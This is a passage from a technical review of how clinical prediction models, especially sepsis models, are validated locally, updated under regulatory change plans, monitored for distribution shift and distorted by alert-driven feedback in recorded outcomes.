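Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that good results in one or two studies can't show that a model works where a hospital intends to use it. Patient populations and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that each hospital should test a model before using it and repeat the test regularly. The hospital first tests the model on past records. It then runs the model in silent mode, recording predictions without showing them to staff, and analysts compare the predictions with what happened to the patients. Youssef and colleagues argue that if a model of hospital readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, people should ask how,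 since patients, care and data collection differ between them. Local tests can also measure whether a model is useful, which depends on what staff at that hospital do with its predictions.

Youssef and colleagues favour retraining and fine-tuning, but their proposal is compatible with a locked model. A hospital can retest the model every few months and leave it alone if it still works, but it can't treat the original approval as permanent. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them internally even once.

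Someone also has to notice problems between tests. Maintenance has long relied on complaints from users, as Davis, Embí and Matheny point out, and patients may already have been at risk by the time users complain. They recommend automatic monitoring and a team that tracks planned changes, such as software updates and new clinical guidelines. Such a team might have prevented the intensive care model's sudden failure when its hospital switched data management software, because the hospital knew the date of the switch in advance.

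### Two sepsis models in new hospitals

Sepsis Watch is a deep learning model developed at Duke University for emergency departments. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes its introduction at Duke and cautions that experience at a single centre may not carry over to other settings. An external validation later applied the model to 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Northeast Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

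Moving models from the US to Germany went much worse. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) reports on neural networks trained on MIMIC-IV, the US intensive care database, and applied without retraining to BerlinICU, which covers 40,132 stays in eight intensive care units at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Their AUROC for predicting sepsis within six hours was 0.84 on US test data and 0.67 in Berlin. At a threshold that caught 80% of cases, each patient without sepsis triggered an average of 0.55 alarms per hour in Berlin, compared with 0.25 in the US data.

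The tasks in Ohio and Berlin were too different for the results to show that Sepsis Watch is the more portable model. Patients with sepsis stand out more in an emergency department, where many people are not very ill, than in intensive care, where almost everyone is seriously ill. In Berlin, 38% of patients *without* sepsis received vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, compared with 33% of US patients *with* sepsis. Signs of severe illness that helped to identify sepsis in the US data would probably have appeared in many Berlin patients without sepsis.

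The definition of sepsis changed too. The Berlin records contained no microbiology results, so the researchers inferred a suspected infection from at least three days of antibiotics. Only 74% of the US sepsis cases had received antibiotics for that long, so the rest might not have counted as sepsis in Berlin. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that one locally trained model's performance on the same 198,494 encounters varied substantially across three definitions.

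Part of the drop between the US and Berlin comes from how the researchers scored the models. Patients without sepsis are usually stable in the hours before discharge, which makes them easy to classify. When the researchers compared patients at similar times after admission, the AUROC on US data fell by 0.06, to about 0.78, while the Berlin figure hardly changed, so the drop between countries shrank from 0.17 to 0.11. Scoring a single prediction six hours before onset lowered the Berlin AUROC to 0.61 for the same model and patients.

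Being in another country may not be the main reason a model does worse. In earlier tests, models trained on MIMIC-IV lost 0.07 on a Swiss database, 0.09 on a Dutch one and 0.10 on another US one. Local habits could explain some of these losses, because the networks' inputs included which measurements were missing, and this partly reflects when doctors at a hospital order tests. In Berlin, the neural networks lost much of their advantage over simple logistic regression, which came close to them and beat them at some prediction horizons.

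To find out how much each factor matters, researchers would need to run both models on the same patients with the same definition and scoring. A hospital deciding whether to use either model can learn more from a silent test on its own patients than from the published AUROCs.

### Changes approved in advance

If a model performs poorly in a local test, the hospital or manufacturer needs a way to change it without restarting the approval process. *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* quotes the FDA's admission that its traditional approach "was not designed for adaptive artificial intelligence".

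In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed that manufacturers submit two documents with a new product: a list of the kinds of change they expect to make, and an "algorithm change protocol" explaining how they will keep the product safe and effective after each change. Once the FDA approved both, the manufacturer could release changes that follow them without another review. *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* adds that a change in the product's intended use would restart the approval process. In its 2021 action plan, the FDA promised guidance on a combined document, the "predetermined change control plan", and in December 2022 Congress added such plans to US device law.

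The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, follows a similar principle. Under Article 43, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements. If the system keeps learning in use, changes that its provider defined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

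These rules allow a compromise between locking a model and letting it adapt freely. For example, a plan for a sepsis model could allow monthly updates to the intercept within set limits, while a new input or a full refit would still go to a reviewer. Whether this works depends on the test in the plan, which the FDA's 2019 paper did not specify.

### Decline through approved updates

A model can get steadily worse even when every update passes a sensible-looking test. Researchers call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where small losses add up if each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved.

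Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Their test uses sensitivity, the share of cases that the model flags, and specificity, the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. An update is acceptable if it improves at least one of these measures and lowers neither by more than 5 percentage points.

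Suppose each update loses 2.5 points on one measure and gains 1.25 on the other, and the two measures take turns:

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| After 1 update | 76.5% | 80.25% |
| After 2 updates | 77.75% | 77.75% |
| After 4 updates | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| After 10 updates | 72.75% | 72.75% |

Every update passes when tested against the previous version, but after two updates the model is worse than the original on both measures, and after ten it has lost more than 6 points on each. When Feng and colleagues simulated updates of this kind, a policy that compared each update with the latest approved version approved about nine on average. Sensitivity ended at 71.5% and specificity at 71.9%.

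They designed this simulation to produce a decline, but a manufacturer could cause one unintentionally by repeatedly simplifying the model or overfitting it to its training data. Manufacturers can also have commercial reasons to make changes that don't help patients. Companies have modified products to extend patents, to sell a supposedly improved version or to make comparison harder for competitors.

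Comparing each update with the original stops the decline in this example, because the second update would fail. But it works badly once a model has improved, since later versions can lose most of the improvement and still beat the original. Feng and colleagues therefore also tested a stricter policy, which requires an update to be acceptable relative to every version approved so far. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 rounds to 0.2. Each test uses some of this error budget, which becomes available again as old tests drop out of the 15-round window.

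The table shows sensitivity averaged over each simulation:

| Policy | Updates get steadily worse | Updates first improve, then alternately worsen and improve | Retraining on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Compare with latest version | 76.1% | 79.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with original | 78.1% | 76.6% | 84.5% |
| Compare with every approved version | 78.4% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
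| Approve everything | Model becomes uninformative | 76.2% | 92.2% |

Never updating was the best policy only when the updates were bad. When the manufacturer retrained the model on growing amounts of data, keeping the model locked did far worse than every other policy, and approving everything did best because testing delays good updates. The strict policy was never the best of the five, but it stayed within a point of the best in the first two simulations. That is a good reason for a hospital to choose it if it can't predict the quality of future updates, although the third simulation shows that caution can substantially reduce performance.

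These results assume that the patient population stays constant, but updates are necessary when it changes. The strict policy still worked under changing conditions as long as the same version remained the better of the two. When the better version kept changing, the policy's average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating, because bad updates looked good at particular times. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for approval policies that limit errors while the data shift. Feng and colleagues doubt that any fully automatic policy can control errors indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest that human experts review the system thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

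### An automatic gate for language models

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built an automatic policy of this kind for language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as which department should receive a customer's message. The system combines abstention with a test for updates, and it monitors incoming data for signs of shift. They tested it on two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

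The system answers only when its estimated risk of error is below a threshold, which it certifies on set-aside labelled cases. It tries thresholds from the strictest to the most permissive. For each one, it calculates an upper limit, at 90% confidence, on the error rate among answered cases. It stops at the first threshold whose limit exceeds the target and uses the last one that passed.

With a target error rate of 10%, the smaller model answered 33% of inputs in nine new conditions and got 5.2% of those wrong on average. The larger model answered 60% and got 6.2% wrong. But over three training runs, the error rate exceeded the target in 4 of 27 tests for the smaller model and 6 of 27 for the larger one. The certificate, like the guarantee of conformal prediction, doesn't extend to new conditions.

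With a stricter target of 5%, the system abstained on every familiar input in five of six runs because it had too few labelled cases to certify such a low error rate. If a threshold lets through 60 labelled cases, for example, a single error among them pushes the upper limit on the error rate above 5%.

When labelled data from a new condition arrive, the system trains an updated model and keeps it only if it meets two requirements:

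1. On 80 new cases held out from training, it corrects significantly more of the current model's answers than it spoils, with a p-value below 0.10.
2. Its accuracy on stored cases from earlier conditions falls by no more than 5 percentage points.

Saeed and colleagues trained each model on three new tasks in turn: banking questions, financial news and customer requests that might fit none of the options. They also included a control stage of familiar data, where an update could not help. On the smaller model, the gate accepted all three useful updates and rejected the control update in every run. Accuracy across all conditions averaged 70.5%, compared with 66.3% to 68.1% for five training methods without a gate.

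The gate accounts for only a small part of this result. Removing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, while training without replayed examples from earlier conditions lowered it by 4.8. The gate's criterion for allowing an update mattered more than having a gate at all. An earlier version allowed an update only if the model had got worse, so the model never adapted to the customer requests, on which it was doing no worse than before but could have done much better. Accuracy with that version was 4.6 points lower. Hospitals that retrain only after performance drops could miss improvements in the same way.

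On the larger model, the gate rejected the financial news update in all three runs, although the update had raised accuracy by 2.5 to 7.5 points on the held-out cases. With only 80 cases, gains of that size are hard to distinguish from chance. If the old and new models differ on 16 cases and the new one is right on 10 of them, accuracy rises by 5 points, but chance alone would produce a gain at least that large about 23% of the time. With four times as many cases and the same proportions, that probability would fall to about 3%, and the update would pass.

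Because of this refusal, the larger model reached 65.9% on financial news, while the other methods reached 68.7% to 73.0%. Its average across all conditions was 79.9%, which was 0.4 to 1.4 points below theirs. The overall differences were not statistically significant, but their direction fits the simulations by Feng and colleagues, in which cautious tests delayed good updates. More labelled cases would reduce this shortfall without loosening the standard.

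The allowance of 5 points for earlier conditions could also allow bio-creep. If each loss is measured against the model then in use, three updates could together lower accuracy on the original task by almost 15 points and still pass. That did not happen here, and accuracy on earlier conditions improved slightly on average. However, the gate accepted at most three updates per run, too few to show what would happen over years of use. Comparing each update with the original model as well would be an easy precaution.

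An accepted update also doesn't make the model reliable enough to answer. Training raised the smaller model's accuracy on banking questions from under 20% to about 55%, but no threshold could meet the 10% target, so the system still abstained on every question. For financial news, the system certified a new threshold on 160 cases. The smaller model then answered only 5 of 400 test inputs and got 2 wrong, while the larger one answered 22 of 300 and got 6 wrong.

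## Can unlabelled data show what has changed?

SHIFT-JEV's update gate requires labelled cases from the new conditions, but test-time adaptation starts without any. Adapting without labels is safe only if the incoming data show which kind of shift has happened, because a correction for one kind can make predictions worse under another.

Suppose a warning sign, such as a high result on a blood test, appears in 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of other patients. If 5% of patients have sepsis, 13.5% of all patients show the sign (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10). One month, that share rises to 20.5%. Sepsis may have become three times as common, which is prevalence shift. The hospital may be admitting more patients of the kind who show the sign, while the risk of sepsis at each test result stays the same, which is covariate shift. Or the laboratory may have bought a new test kit that reads high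 in 17% of patients without sepsis instead of 10%, which is concept shift.

| Situation | Patients with the sign | Patients with sepsis | Risk for a patient with the sign | Expected cases among 50 patients with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 13.5% | 5% | 30% | 15 |
| Sepsis has tripled | 20.5% | 15% | 59% | 29 |
| The mix of patients has changed | 20.5% | 7% | 30% | 15 |
| A new assay reads high | 20.5% | 5% | 20% | 10 |

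The unlabelled data are identical in the last three rows, but the risk estimate for patients with the sign should double if sepsis has tripled, stay the same if the mix has changed, and fall by a third if the assay has changed. Some test-time methods re-estimate the mean and standard deviation of a network's features. Doing the same for the test results, using recent patients, would help with the new assay but could hide a real outbreak.

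Checking what happened to 50 patients with the sign would distinguish the outbreak from the assay, because chance typically moves these counts by only about three. It would not reliably distinguish the assay from a new mix of patients. With 200 patients, the expected counts for those two explanations would be 39 and 59, and chance would seldom make one look like the other. Calling the laboratory might answer the question sooner.

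Other inputs in real records can help. If temperatures and heart rates have risen along with the test results, an outbreak is more likely than a new assay. But we can only infer this if we know how sepsis affects temperature and heart rate, and if those effects haven't changed.

Some changes don't show up in unlabelled data. If sepsis doubles from 5% to 10% while a better assay cuts the false positive rate from 10% to 6%, the share of patients with the sign stays at about 13.5%, but the risk of sepsis among those patients rises from 30% to 59%. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a test in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed but the inputs did not, and every label-free measure monitored showed a change of exactly zero.

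### Why more unlabelled data does not help

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that the problem has no general solution. They considered algorithms that receive labelled cases from the old environment and any number of unlabelled cases from the new one. In one example, the training cases all fall on odd-numbered points on a line and have the label 0, while the new cases all fall on the even-numbered points in between. The new cases might all be 0 or all be 1. Both possibilities fit the data, and both satisfy covariate shift, since no point has two labels. Any rule's error rates under the two possibilities add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time under one of them.

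Real labels seldom flip between similar patients like this, so it is natural to assume that some simple rule works well in both environments. If one does, and the old and new inputs are similar enough, learning is possible. But a hospital can't use unlabelled data to check whether a simple rule works well in the new environment, because that depends on the new labels.

Ben-David and colleagues also examined reweighting, a common form of adaptation that gives more weight to training cases resembling the new ones. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and the label 1 everywhere else. The model can only choose one cut-off, predicting 1 below it and 0 above. The best choice is 0.7, which is wrong only for inputs above 0.9. If all the new inputs lie above 0.9, reweighting gives almost all the weight to the training cases in that region,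 which all have the label 1, so the cut-off moves up to 1. The algorithm receives the same data whether the new cases have the label 1 or the label 0, but the error falls from 100% to zero if the label is 1 and rises from zero to 100% if it is 0.

Measuring a model's accuracy without labels is no easier than correcting the model. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that unlabelled data can determine accuracy in a new environment only when the assumptions also determine the new relation between inputs and outcomes. In the blood test example, a rule that predicts sepsis whenever the sign is present is wrong for 11.5% of patients if sepsis has tripled and for 17.5% if the assay has changed.

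A larger unlabelled sample doesn't solve this problem. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies prediction sets that must contain the true outcome at a chosen rate for each class separately. Unlimited unlabelled data would describe the new inputs perfectly but couldn't show which labels go with them. A procedure that meets the chosen rate however the labels match the inputs has to return needlessly large sets in some of those cases.

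Han and colleagues also calculated how many labels would fix the problem. For a 90% target in each of two classes, at 90% confidence, their procedure needs at least 36 labelled cases per class before it can rule anything out. If 5% of patients have sepsis, a hospital would have to label about 720 randomly chosen patients to find 36 with sepsis. Halving the error in the thresholds takes roughly four times as many labels.

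### Estimating a change in prevalence

Unlabelled data become informative once an assumption excludes the rival explanations. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia model trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it suddenly flags 5% of them. If patients with and without pneumonia look the same as before, only a rise in prevalence can explain the extra flags, and its size follows from simple algebra. In the blood test example, with *q* as the new share of patients with sepsis:

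0.205 = 0.80q + 0.10(1 − q)

q = (0.205 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.15

Their method, black box shift estimation (BBSE), works with any model's predictions. It estimates the new prevalence from how often the model flags cases and non-cases in old labelled data, and how often it raises a flag overall in the new data. Newer estimators, such as the one in *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025), start from the same equation. A hospital could use the new prevalence to correct its model's intercept without waiting for outcomes.

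The model can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as it flags cases and non-cases at different rates and its training data included both. But a weak model makes the estimate much less precise, because the calculation divides by the difference between those two rates. With 1,000 new patients, the standard error of *q* is about 2 percentage points in this example. If the sign appeared in only 30% of septic patients, the standard error would be about 5 points. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes another family of methods, which find the prevalence that best fits the new data, using the model's predicted probabilities in place of the true ones. Those methods depend on good calibration, and naive versions did worse than BBSE.

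All of this fails if the assay caused the change. BBSE would still return 15%, and the corrected model would give patients with the sign a 59% risk when their true risk is 20%. Data from more patients would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate. As *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) explains, a change in inputs implies a change in prevalence only if the distribution of inputs within each class has stayed the same.

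Lipton and colleagues consider this a strong assumption but a reasonable one in diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms. It didn't hold for the prostate cancer model described earlier, whose intercept needed almost twice the change that the new prevalence implied.

### What different alarms detect

A system might still diagnose the shift by running several detectors and noting which ones respond. Saeed and colleagues tried this with SHIFT-JEV, feeding it streams of 200 familiar inputs followed by 200 from changed conditions. The table gives the share of streams in which each detector raised an alarm, for the smaller and then the larger language model:

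| What the detector monitors | New subject matter | Requests that may fit no option | Prevalence shift | Altered list of options | No shift (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's top probability | 98% / 97% | 98% / 94% | 0% / 0% | 34% / 8% | 2% / 5% |
| Distance from familiar inputs | 97% / 98% | 98% / 98% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 6% / 5% |
| Counts of predicted labels | 97% / 94% | 94% / 98% | 95% / 99% | 70% / 64% | 6% / 10% |

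The first two detectors missed prevalence shift because each input still looked familiar and the model was as confident as before. The third detector, which follows the logic of BBSE, caught it after about 36 inputs. When only half the later inputs came from the changed conditions, it still caught the shift in 80% of streams for the smaller model and 86% for the larger. Its false alarm rate exceeded the 5% that Saeed and colleagues aimed for.

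The label counts also raised an alarm under every other kind of shift, so that alarm alone doesn't identify the cause. Combining it with the distance detector narrows the possibilities, because new subject matter usually triggers both. But changing the list of options, for example by reordering them, often triggered only the label-count alarm, as prevalence shift did. An automatic prevalence correction would then adjust for a prevalence shift that hadn't happened.

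An alarm can justify more caution even when the system doesn't know what has changed. After an alarm, SHIFT-JEV switches to a stricter threshold for answering. On general-knowledge questions, this cut the share of streams that exceeded the 10% error target from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger. On customer requests that might fit no option, the smaller model exceeded the target more often after the switch, in 38% of streams instead of 20%. It answered fewer requests but was no less likely to be wrong on those it answered.

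### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg and colleagues followed their impossibility proof with a practical method, average thresholded confidence. It uses labelled data from the old environment to set a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model is right 90% of the time there, 90% of its predictions lie above the threshold. If only 75% do in the new environment, the method estimates an accuracy of 75%. Across many image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

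Another approach compares models with each other. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, used the fact that, under many shifts, models that do better on ordinary images also do better on shifted ones, in a regular way. After a standard rescaling, the points fall on a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

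Different models' accuracies in the old and new environments can fall on a line, Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + *b*, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. When they do, the rates at which pairs of models agree often fall on the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so an analyst can estimate *a* and *b* from it and use them to convert a known old accuracy into an estimate of the new one. If *a* is 0.75 and *b* is 0, for instance, an old accuracy of 95% becomes about 89%.

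For many shifts the points were too scattered for this to work, until Kim and colleagues adapted the models. The estimation errors below are average gaps, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy:

| Images | Model's error rate: none / Tent | Estimation error, agreement: none / Tent | Estimation error, confidence: none / Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 31.4% / 15.4% | 5.9 / 0.8 | 8.3 / 4.3 |
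| ImageNet-C | 80.4% / 56.6% | 6.0 / 4.6 | 4.0 / 6.0 |
| Breast tissue, new hospital | 34.1% / 14.4% | 13.5 / 2.3 | 14.9 / 3.0 |
| Wildlife cameras, new locations | 50.3% / 47.4% | 2.8 / 3.0 | 7.1 / 5.4 |

Their explanation is that adaptation simplifies the shift inside the network. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the average internal representation of each class pointed in a different direction than on clean images (a cosine similarity of 0.69, where 1 means the same direction). After adaptation the similarity was 0.99, so the noise changed little except the scale of the representation. For simple linear classifiers, a pure change of scale puts accuracies exactly on a line. The effect was weaker in networks without batch normalisation and in a method that adapts only the final layer.

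The approach also partly solves the earlier problem of tuning without labels. If all versions of an adapted model lie on one line, the version that does best on old labelled data should also do best on the new data. On the breast tissue images, settings chosen this way came within 0.6 percentage points of the best available accuracy on average. But when Kim and colleagues chose the size of Tent's updates on ImageNet-C in the same way, accuracy was 9.7 points below the best available.

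These results don't contradict the impossibility proofs, because the benchmarks supply the missing assumption that the correct labels stay the same. A noisy picture of a frog is still a picture of a frog. A hospital can't assume that a test reading still means what it used to. Models trained on the old assay would all treat a high reading as a sign of sepsis, so they would agree just as often whether sepsis had tripled or the assay had changed.

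### A test on sepsis records

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues tested unlabelled adaptation on sepsis prediction in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*. They used intensive care records from one Boston hospital to predict, four hours after admission, whether a patient would develop sepsis within a week. By 2017 to 2019, the AUROC of their model from 2008 to 2010, described earlier, had fallen by 0.090 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.101), the largest drop among the four outcomes they studied.

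They then trained models on labelled data from 2008 to 2016 and added up to 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017 to 2019. The algorithms penalised the network when its internal representations or predictions differed between the old and new patients. At an alert threshold of 10%, the models gave these results for 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, 11 of them with sepsis:

| Training data | Cases missed | False alarms |
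|---|---|---|
| Labelled, 2008–2010 | 5 | 32 |
| Labelled, 2008–2016 | 3 | 29 |
| Labelled, 2008–2016, plus 1,500 unlabelled from 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| Labelled, 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

The unlabelled patients made almost no difference, however many Guo and colleagues used. Across all four outcomes, some of the adapted models did significantly better than ordinarily trained models and others did significantly worse, but the differences were always small. Increasing the penalty didn't help.

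Newer labels did help. Adding the labelled patients from 2011 to 2016 raised the AUROC by up to 0.049 across the four outcomes, although some of that gain may come from having more data rather than newer data. The model trained only on 2017 to 2019 is better evidence that newer data helps, because it ranked sepsis patients better than the model trained on 2008 to 2016 despite training on about 5,000 patients instead of 12,000.

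*On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) offers a possible reason for the failure. It describes a case in which the representations of the old and new data match and the model does well on the old data but fails on the new data. Prevalence shift can cause this. If 5% of old patients and 15% of new ones have sepsis, a network that makes the old and new groups look identical can't separate all the septic patients from the healthy ones. In the Boston records, however, the share of patients with sepsis fell only from 12.7% to 10.6%, so prevalence can't be the whole explanation.

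The experiment matched distributions during training, so it doesn't show how Tent or a newer test-time method would perform on the same records. On the medical images described earlier, newer methods raised accuracy but hardly improved the AUROC.

### Monitoring a model that adapts

If nobody can be sure that an adaptation will help, an operator can at least try to notice when it has gone wrong. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an alarm for this. It tracks the average error rate of the adapting model since deployment and compares it with the original model's error rate on labelled data from the old environment. The alarm goes off when

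lower limit on average error since deployment > upper limit on original error + tolerance

The limits allow for random variation and remain valid no matter how often the operator checks. In most of the experiments, the tolerance was 5 percentage points, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm was at most 20%, however long the deployment lasted.

With labels, that guarantee needs little more than independent cases. Without them, the monitor has to infer errors from the model's uncertainty. It flags every prediction whose top probability is below a threshold and uses the relation

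error rate now ≥ share flagged now − share flagged but correct in the old data

Suppose the monitor flagged 15% of the old cases and the model was right on a third of those, so flagged but correct predictions made up 5% of all cases. If the monitor now flags 40% of cases, the error rate is at least 35%. This holds only if any increase in flagged but correct predictions, as a share of all cases, is no larger than the share of all cases that are unflagged errors. A model that became less confident but stayed accurate would break this assumption and could set off a false alarm.

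The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the alarm can miss a failure without violating it. For example, if a blood test result comes to mean something different but the model remains confident, the share of flagged cases doesn't change and the alarm doesn't go off.

The alarm worked well in tests on images. It went off within 25 steps on heavily corrupted ImageNet images for every adaptation method tested. It did not go off on ordinary images, or on satellite photographs where the error rate had risen but remained within the limit. It also went off when Schirmer and colleagues deliberately made a model collapse onto one class. This is surprising because the monitor relies on uncertainty, and a collapsed model can be very confident. The monitor probably detected the collapse because it resets its flagging threshold after each update by running the adapted model on 1,000 labelled old cases,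 where a collapsed model also makes obvious mistakes.

The monitor failed for methods that adapt only the final layer, because their uncertainty no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. Replacing uncertainty with the distance to the nearest class fixed this, but an operator has to know that the replacement is necessary. Checking whether uncertainty still separates right answers from wrong ones requires labelled cases from the new environment.

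Averaging over the whole deployment also delays the alarm. If a model has had a 10% error rate for 900 batches and the rate jumps to 40%, the average takes another 180 batches to reach 15%, even if the monitor has every label. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that such delays may be too long where late detection does much more harm than a false alarm, and they suggest accepting a weaker guarantee against false alarms to detect changes sooner.

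## Can outcomes recorded after deployment be trusted?

Labelled outcomes can answer questions that unlabelled data cannot. But once a hospital starts using a model, staff act on its alerts, and their actions change which outcomes the hospital records. Recalibrating on those records then fits the model to outcomes it helped produce.

Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* for systems that update continually from routine records, because occasional revisions come too late. The second version of EuroSCORE, a heart surgery risk model, came 13 years after the first. But they cite a warning in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) that using a model can change the data and therefore the model's performance. Jenkins and colleagues concede that continuous monitoring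 won't solve every problem of this kind.

### When treatment prevents the outcome

Suppose a model correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of sepsis if no alert is raised, and the alert threshold is 20%. Without alerts, 40 would develop sepsis. The alerts lead to early treatment, which prevents 25 of these cases, so the hospital records only 15. To an analyst, the model now seems to overestimate the risk almost threefold. Recalibration lowers the predicted risk for such patients to 15%, which is below the threshold. The next 100 similar patients trigger no alerts, and 40 develop sepsis.

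If each update uses only the latest 100 patients, the risk then returns to 40% and the cycle repeats. Over time, an average of 27.5 in 100 patients develop sepsis, compared with 15 if nobody had recalibrated the model. Pooling all outcomes since deployment makes the swings smaller, but the estimate stays near 20%, the level at which alerts switch on and off. About one group in five gets no alerts, and an average of 20 in 100 patients develop sepsis.

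Both 15% and 40% are correct. The risk is 15% if staff receive an alert and act on it, and 40% if they don't. The decision to send an alert depends on the difference between the two, which ordinary recalibration doesn't estimate. *Making predictions under interventions* describes the same limitation in QRISK, a score that doctors in the UK use to help decide whether to offer a patient a statin. The score doesn't show how much the statin would lower that patient's risk.

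Replacing the model has the same problem as recalibrating it. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows that a new score can be miscalibrated if its training data come from a period when an older score was already guiding treatment.

Prevention can also make a good model look useless. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated giving an extra treatment to patients flagged by a published hospital model with an AUROC of 0.86. As the share of flagged patients treated and the share of bad outcomes the treatment prevented both approached 100%, the measured AUROC fell to 0.24, although the model hadn't changed. An AUROC below 0.5 means that flagged patients did better than unflagged ones, which is what successful alerts should achieve. Ansari, Baur and Admon, who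 first published this result in 2025 with Karandeep Singh, warn that a hospital could respond to such a fall by abandoning an effective model.

### When the alert creates the outcome

Alerts can also add cases to the record. In the 2026 study of Epic's second sepsis model, Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 criteria, a standard research definition. A patient counted as having sepsis only if all of these were true:

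- A clinician ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid.
- The patient received at least two doses of antibiotics, the first between 72 hours before and 24 hours after that order.
- A score for organ dysfunction rose by at least 2 points around the same time.

The first two depend on what clinicians suspect, which an alert is meant to influence. Suppose that 15 of 100 flagged patients have an infection and would have met the criteria anyway. Another 30 have failing organs for other reasons, such as heart failure. If the alerts lead clinicians to order cultures and antibiotics for 10 of those 30 as a precaution, the hospital records 25 cases. The share of alerts that seem correct rises from 15% to 25%, although no more patients have an infection. Recalibration would then raise the predicted risk for similar patients, which could lead to more alerts and more precautionary orders.

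The definition can also hide missed cases. If a low score reassures staff and a patient with sepsis never receives antibiotics, the record contains no case and the low score counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis left out untreated sepsis and that alerts may have inflated the model's accuracy by prompting clinicians to place orders.

They give two reasons to think the effect was limited. Sepsis was about as common after the new model went live as before. All four health systems had also been using alerts from the first version, and only the model behind the alerts changed.

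These checks make a sudden jump in recorded cases unlikely, but they can't show how many cases alerts create in total. If the historical rates came from years when the first version was already prompting orders, both the historical and current rates include cases created by alerts. The total could also remain stable because alerts prevent about as many cases as they create.

This problem remains even when researchers count only predictions made before a clinician had ordered tests or antibiotics, as Wong and colleagues also did. An alert that prompts an order comes before that order, so the alert still counts as a successful early prediction.

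The comparison between Epic's two versions has a related weakness, because only the second version sent alerts during the study while the first ran silently. Cases the alerts created would count in the second version's favour, and cases they prevented would count against it. The study can't separate these effects from a real difference in accuracy.

### Retraining on contaminated outcomes

Several groups have simulated what happens when a hospital keeps retraining a model on outcomes that the model's alerts have changed. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues did this in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), using records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one scenario, they divided intensive care records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death, and retrained it after each period. They set the alert threshold to catch 90% of deaths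 and assumed that some of the correct alerts saved the patient.

When only 5% of correct alerts saved a life, one round of retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors who triggered no alert, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the example of the 100 patients. Performance roughly stabilised after two or three rounds.

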